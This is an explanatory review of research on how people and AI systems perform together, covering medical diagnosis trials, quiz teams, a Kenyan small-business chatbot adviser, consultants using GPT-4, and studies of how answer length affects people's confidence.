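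| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often needs a person's idea plus a lot of routine work that an AI can do.

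They illustrate the last two rows with an experiment that used the same screen, and an AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems in the study. The study's explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the effect may arise simply because a stronger person knows the answer to more of the cases that the AI gets wrong.

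The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular use. The analysis also covers only tasks that a person and an AI can each do alone. Comparing the pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone tilts the result slightly against the pair, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

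Newer evidence doesn't support reading that as a sign that people and AI were learning to work together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their work in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), covering only generative AI, such as chatbots. They found that people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The first figure comes from 1,955 results in 420 papers, but only 171 of those results included the AI's performance alone. In the other nine-tenths, nobody can tell whether the person added anything.

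AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The update included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so the newest models are probably under-represented.

### Explanations that make people agree

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. On three sets of problems, they found that people and AI together could do better than either alone. Explanations did not increase the gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

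Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's results only when the AI alone was better than both the person and the pair. To see how this can happen, suppose that in the example with 100 cases, an explanation leads the person to accept half of the answers they would otherwise have rejected, whether right or wrong. On average the person now corrects 1.5 errors instead of 3 and overturns 2.5 right answers instead of 5, so the joint score rises from 88 to 89. The pair improves even though the explanation did not help the person tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that only increases agreement can raise this pair's score no higher than 90, the AI's own score.

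### Doctors with language models

Researchers have tested doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone on several kinds of medical case. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through up to six diagnostic cases, with or without GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians answered questions about what to do next for a patient, such as whether to order a biopsy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on both. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, with help from an AI that cited its sources.

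| Task | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, AI that compares opinions | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Skin disease, AI with sources | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone on any of these tasks. In the second and third rows, the gap between them could be due to chance. (Everett and colleagues give the AI's score as 87% in their results but 90% in their summary.)

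The result of the first trial, which people quote most often, is not clear-cut. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's benefit to doctors runs from −4 to 8 percentage points, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The AI alone also had an advantage because the researchers had refined its instructions, while the doctors wrote their own. The trial did not test whether this explains the gap.

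Everett and colleagues removed some of that difficulty by building the instructions into the system, so that doctors only had to paste in the case. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, which is not a significant difference. But when doctors pasted in their own answers with the case, the AI's analysis seemed to follow theirs, even though it was instructed to analyse the case first, so its second opinion was not always independent.

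In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case. Physicians earned points for good suggestions and lost none for bad ones, so those with GPT-4 may have scored higher partly because they wrote longer answers.

The skin disease study is detailed enough to repeat the arithmetic with real decisions. The AI's score and the ceiling below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

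| | Right answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 |
| Physicians with AI | 608 |
| AI alone | 644 |
| Either the physician or the AI right | 692 |

The AI was wrong in 48 cases that the physician had answered correctly, and physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them. But they ended up wrong in 67 cases that the AI had got right, so copying the AI every time would have given them 36 more right answers. In these pairs, rejecting or failing to adopt right advice led to more wrong answers than accepting wrong advice did.

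Citations had much the same effect as Bansal's explanations, making physicians more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. When physicians thought a source supported the AI's answer, they switched to correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they kept their own correct answer against wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% when they saw no support. The second comparison rests on 48 decisions, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

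All these AIs were well behind the best available in 2026. The current version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a newer trial, which used GPT-5.4 in April 2026. In it, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. They did better with AI than without it, but still scored below leading models working alone. Some hardly used the AI, and those who did use it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case.

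The physicians also left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions. If they had added everything it recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the AI did. So the physicians still knew things that the AI had missed. The scoring penalised harmful suggestions but ignored financial cost, so it may overrate long combined plans that would require a hospital to pay for more tests.

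Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed trials of this kind and also found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone. They describe the evidence as highly uncertain.

### Choosing when to let the AI answer

A person can also *delegate*, letting the AI act without first seeing its answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a quiz tournament. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, each chose two AI teammates per round from a pool of 16.

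On some questions, any player could interrupt with an answer, and wrong interruptions lost points. Teams could not review what their AI was about to say, but they could mute it for the rest of the game. The researchers estimated that muting benefited eight of the nine teams. Those teams got 79% of the gain they could have had with perfect knowledge of what was coming.

Teams were worse at deciding when to mute an AI than at choosing which one to mute. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones came almost ten questions too soon on average, in a twenty-question game. A few wrong answers are weak evidence about an AI's ability, so a team that reacts at once may mute a good one, but waiting for better evidence loses points in the meantime.

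On other questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw its AIs' answers and then decided.

| | Right |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| At least one right answer among the team and its AIs | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is clear complementarity, even though the AIs were better than the people on average. The teams scored slightly higher than they could have by only choosing between existing answers, because discussion sometimes produced a right answer that neither the players nor the AIs had given. The ceiling of 96 in the earlier example also applies only if the person and the AI never come up with a new answer together.

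The setting favoured the teams. The question writers targeted known weaknesses of both people and AI, so people could often answer questions that the AIs could not, and vice versa. The AIs ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models would probably miss fewer of the questions that people can answer. The players also had two AIs to compare and got better at choosing between them during the tournament. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct alternative 64.5% of the time.

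### What happens as the AI's lead grows

Suppose the person in the first example stays at 80 right answers while the AI improves. The person still knows the answer in 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong, and corrects the AI in half of those cases. The person also still overturns the AI's answer in 5 of every 16 cases that the AI gets right and the person would have got wrong alone.

| AI alone | AI errors the person could correct | Right AI answers the person might overturn | Joint score |
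|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 12 | 82.3 |
| 90 | 6 | 16 | 88.0 |
| 95 | 3 | 18 | 90.9 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 19.6 | 93.2 |

The joint score keeps rising, so the person gains more and more from the AI's help. But the pair goes from scoring 2.3 points above the AI alone to 5.8 points below it. When the AI scores 99, the person could overturn only fewer than one in 65 of those right answers without lowering its score.

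People who perform furthest below an AI can therefore gain the most from using it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students found the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with a language model and 32.4% without one. This improvement doesn't show that they could correct the model when it was wrong.

People would probably overrule a better AI less often. That would bring the joint score closer to the AI's, but people might also stop noticing the AI's remaining errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who assessed applications with a better AI were less careful and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

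An organisation can also get a second check from another AI. Wu and colleagues found that models did better when they reviewed work by a different company's model than when they reviewed their own, although a weak final reviewer could make the result worse. A person who checks an AI's answers therefore has to add something a second model would miss.

### Giving people and AI different cases

The losses in the table come from letting the person overrule the AI on any case. An alternative is to divide the cases between them. Suppose the AI in the first example marks 15 of the 100 cases as uncertain, and that it would get 8 of those right while the person would get 11. The AI gets 82 of the other 85 right. If the person decides the 15 uncertain cases and the AI decides the rest, together they get 93 right. That is more than either would get alone, and the person decides 15 cases instead of 100.

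This works only if the AI, or some other rule, can pick out cases on which the person does better. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. But in the quiz tournament, when people and AIs disagreed, the AIs' stated confidence was hardly better than chance at showing who was right.

Researchers have rarely tested a fixed division of work between people and AI. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that gave each separate parts of a task, and their average gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or AI alone could be due to chance. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had better joint results (*p* = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

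A Swedish breast-screening trial was a much larger test of sorting cases, though it did not test complementarity. It included 105,915 women, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the trial, an AI sent low- or intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

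Screening with the AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers, according to Epocrates. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, and radiologists had less reading to do with the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the AI also advised the radiologists on the scans they were reading, so sorting may not account for all of the improvement. A radiologist still read every scan, and the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone.

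### Reasons other than accuracy

A score of 88 can be better than a score of 90 if some mistakes are worse than others. If the 3 errors the person corrects are dangerous overdoses, and overturning the 5 right answers leads to 5 unnecessary blood tests, most patients would prefer the person and AI together to the AI alone.

An AI's score on a written case also measures only part of a doctor's job. In the diagnosis trial, clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up. Goh and colleagues say their results don't justify letting a language model diagnose patients without a doctor's oversight, because the trial did not test skills such as interviewing patients.

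In some settings, law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to an AI. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that improving on the unaided person is then a sensible goal, even if the AI alone would score higher. A patient may also want a named person to be responsible for a decision. But that responsibility doesn't give a doctor the time or knowledge to check the AI's answer. Developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, according to Wu and colleagues, who doubt that people can keep doing this as the volume grows.

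They expect clinicians to move towards auditing AI systems instead. An auditor examines a sample of past decisions and can change or stop the system, but can't overturn individual right answers. If 1% of an AI's decisions contain a serious error, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Checking the sample at ten minutes per decision takes 50 hours, whether the AI has made ten thousand decisions or ten million. The auditor still has to recognise the error, but can spend longer on each sampled case or ask a specialist, which nobody could do for every decision.

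## Business and medical advice from chatbots

The doctors and quiz teams in those trials were given a case and a question. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a shop more profitable, or whether a headache needs a doctor, must first decide what to ask and which facts to mention. The reply may contain several suggestions, and the person must then choose which to believe and carry out.

### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

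*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot business adviser with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and cybercafes. About half could send unlimited questions over WhatsApp to the adviser, which was based on GPT-4. It usually answered a question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a suggestion's number to learn more about it. The other owners got a standard business guide, which only one of them mentioned when describing changes to the business.

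The researchers surveyed the owners about their revenue and profits four times over the next two months. They had planned in advance to compare businesses that were above and below the median before the trial. The effect sizes below come from the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, and the *p*-values, which Otis and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, come from its appendix.

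| | Effect of the adviser on revenue and profits | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | No clear effect | 0.32 |
| Weaker businesses | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 |
| Stronger businesses | Over 15% better | 0.09 |

The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was also statistically significant (*p* = 0.02). But two months is short enough that an owner who pays for advertising in the first month may look worse off at the end of the second, even if the new customers eventually cover the cost.

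### Which suggestions the owners acted on

Owners of weak and strong businesses asked similar questions and got similar answers. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from an owner's questions which kind of business they ran, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Owners received about 24 suggestions on average, but heavy users raised that average. The median was 13 for weaker businesses and 11 for stronger ones. A typical owner sent about nine messages in two months, and replies averaged about 167 words, so the owner had roughly 1,500 words to read. Most people could read that in ten minutes, so the amount of text is unlikely to have been the problem.

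*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article about the trial in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that every owner received both generic suggestions, such as lowering prices, and more specific ones, but that the groups differed in what they did next. About 51% of the weaker owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their businesses, compared with 39% of those with the guide. The stronger owners with the adviser used 20% more unusual words in their descriptions than those with the guide, which suggests that they made changes suited to their particular businesses. One rented out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a different source of power for blackouts.

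A generic suggestion to cut prices could do harm. Suppose a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. Cutting the price by 10% halves the profit on each item, from 20 shillings to 10, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same. The adviser had only what the owner typed, which would rarely be enough to predict whether sales would double.

This account of the losses is still tentative. In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues concluded that weaker owners did worse because they had asked for help with harder problems. After further analysis of the same messages, they instead attributed the losses to which advice the owners chose. Nobody observed how the owners chose, and some may have recognised the better suggestions but lacked the money for them. Renting out gaming equipment, for example, requires buying it first, while cutting prices requires no savings.

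The trial also can't show whether fewer suggestions would have helped, because the adviser had the same instructions for every owner. With a single suggestion, weaker owners wouldn't have had to choose, but they might have done no better if that suggestion had been to cut prices.

### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which AI helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. The researchers gave about half of the consultants 18 short tasks on launching a new shoe, which GPT-4 could do well. The others had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers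 tested this problem beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong without a person's guidance.

Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand problem: right answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
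| Brand problem: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand problem: coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the brand problem, consultants with GPT-4 gave fewer right answers than those without it, but argued for their answers more persuasively. Those who also received instruction did no better than those with GPT-4 alone and may have done worse, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

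Wrong answers also became more persuasive. Without AI, right answers scored about 6.0 for coherence and wrong ones 5.3. GPT-4 raised the scores of wrong answers by 1.4 to 1.8 points, to about 7. A manager who judged recommendations by the quality of their arguments would therefore tend to prefer a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it.

The drop in correct answers comes from one problem, which the researchers designed so that a 2023 model would get it wrong. A member of the team writes in One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs* that finding such a problem "wasn't easy". The experiment therefore doesn't show how often consultants would face one at work. Current models would probably make better use of the interview notes.

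On the shoe tasks, consultants gained on average, and those who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task gained most. The Kenyan results may have gone the other way because the work was different. Consultants could hand in text written by GPT-4, and graders scored that text. Shop owners could benefit from a well-written plan only after they had picked a suggestion, carried it out and seen how customers responded.

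### Where diagnoses went missing in the Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a trial at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers also recorded the conversations between people and chatbots, which show where useful information was lost.

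Three groups had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers the questions itself, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
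| Model mentions it in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists it in the final answer | Under 35% | Under 35% | Under 35% |

People without a chatbot named a relevant condition in a little under half of their answers, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as those of chatbot users.

The figure in the second row is about 26 percentage points lower than in the first. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's replies.

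The models contributed to this loss too. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Part of the gap may also come from a difference in the questions. The researchers asked the models for possible conditions, while a user who asked only what to do might have received sensible advice without a diagnosis.

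At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Two or three conditions should fit in working memory, even on Cowan's estimate of about four items. Participants may have forgotten a condition mentioned early in a long conversation, but their near-random choices suggest that they mainly had trouble telling which condition fitted the symptoms. One participant explained a decision by saying the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

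The models were less useful for deciding what to do. On their own, they chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used them were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the group without a chatbot. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Participants in the trial were acting out somebody else's symptoms, which they had to find in a page of text. The trial can't show whether people who are really ill would describe their symptoms more fully or leave out more because they are frightened.

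Testing a medical chatbot with AI-simulated patients is cheaper than recruiting people, but it would have missed much of the problem in Bean and colleagues' study. When language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their performance on a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did on it.

### Longer answers and confidence

If people judge advice by how confident it seems, the length of an answer could influence them even when the extra words add nothing useful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024) tested this by having people estimate the probability that a model's answer to a factual question was right. The replies came in three lengths: a full explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short explanation (24 to 34 words), and a reply of about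 nine words that gave only the answer and the model's confidence level.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person gave a right answer a higher probability of being correct than a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would give 50%. The analysis favoured there being no real difference between the two. The models' own internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78% on the same measure, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

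Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the responses they had collected, keeping only those whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. People were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in these responses. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, though, because most of them knew too little about the subject to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Such a warning is more useful to someone who can look the matter up or ask a specialist.

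The best answer length for catching mistakes is unclear. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 answers from GPT-5, seven of which contained a planted false conclusion. The professionals caught an estimated 54% of the false conclusions in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But there were only two or three false answers of each length, and every answer was about a different question, so the mistakes in the medium-length answers may have been more obvious.

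Length may matter more for understanding. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) finds that each extra 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding. The tutor may have written more when a student was already lost, so shortening its replies might not have helped. Concrete detail was associated with better understanding even after controlling for length.

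A complete answer can also be harder to follow. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), the ChatGPT answers that five physicians rated as more complete and accurate were harder for ten laypeople to understand. The sample is very small, but anyone writing medical advice faces this conflict, because a caution that matters to one patient is extra reading for another.

Other studies found no effect of length on what people chose or valued. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports that people were significantly more likely to choose the more sustainable option when the explanation described its benefits or what other people had chosen, but not when the explanation was longer. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), the median length of a first reply ranged from 87 words for Gemini to 191 for Claude, but the number of words people received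 did not predict how far a conversation shifted their values. Neither result conflicts with the finding on confidence, since someone can feel surer of an answer without acting differently.

These studies are about the length of an answer, not the number of recommendations in it, so a designer can't use them to decide whether to give a shop owner one suggestion or five.

### What a stronger model would fix

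The Kenyan, consultant and Oxford trials used models from 2023 and 2024. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes of its own, such as giving opposite advice to two people with the same symptoms, but newer models have not been equally reliable at every kind of medical advice. A 2025 test of 16 ChatGPT models, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, found that newer models were no better overall than older ones at judging how urgently a patient needed care. The best model was right 78% of the time. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect typical use and that it had designed the product for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context.

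Chatbots did much better with psychiatric emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots underestimated only 5.5% of these emergencies. Such large differences between tests suggest that better training could remove many of the remaining mistakes.

Even a model that never missed a diagnosis would not have been enough by itself to help the Oxford participants. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations on average, while participants listed one in at most 34.5% of cases, about half as often. If the models had mentioned one every time and that ratio had stayed the same, participants would have listed one in about half of cases, roughly the same as people without a chatbot. A stronger model might also raise the ratio by explaining its suggestions more clearly, but only a trial with real users could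 show this.

Chatbots could ask better questions to recover some of what users leave out. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an analysis of conversations in which people sought advice, found that models sometimes recognised a vague request and asked for more detail, but that their advice was still less specific. Clarifying questions may also lead people to check answers less. In the experiment *Is That Clear?* (November 2026), people whose chatbot asked clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing its answer and opened 1.1 sources per answer, compared with 81 seconds and 1.6 sources for people whose chatbot did not. They may have assumed that because the chatbot had asked about their needs, its answer met them.

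The problem of choosing among suggestions is harder to fix. A stronger model could rank its suggestions or give only the best one, but it would need detailed information about the person's situation. With a shop's accounts, it could calculate how many extra sales a price cut would require, but customers' reactions would still be a guess, as they are for the owner. A single recommendation also leaves the user with nothing to compare it against if it is wrong. Even the physicians in the skin disease study by Chanda and colleagues sometimes abandoned a correct answer for the AI's incorrect one.

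A chatbot has the least control over whether people carry out its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, though people may say they followed advice when they only meant to. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly, so they don't accept everything they read.

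Patients often need a doctor's agreement to act on medical advice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, in which patients could discuss their symptoms with a chatbot before an appointment. The researchers point out that AI training encourages caution about medication, so patients may arrive asking for tests instead of drugs. A patient could remember the advice perfectly and still leave with a different treatment, because the doctor makes the final decision.

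Google has tested a chatbot designed to help patients prepare for medical appointments. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports on a trial offered to 5,960 adults in the United States, which compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions that took patients through a fixed series of steps. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient, and people who had them more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Patients answered the survey right after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether they remembered their questions at the appointment or asked them.
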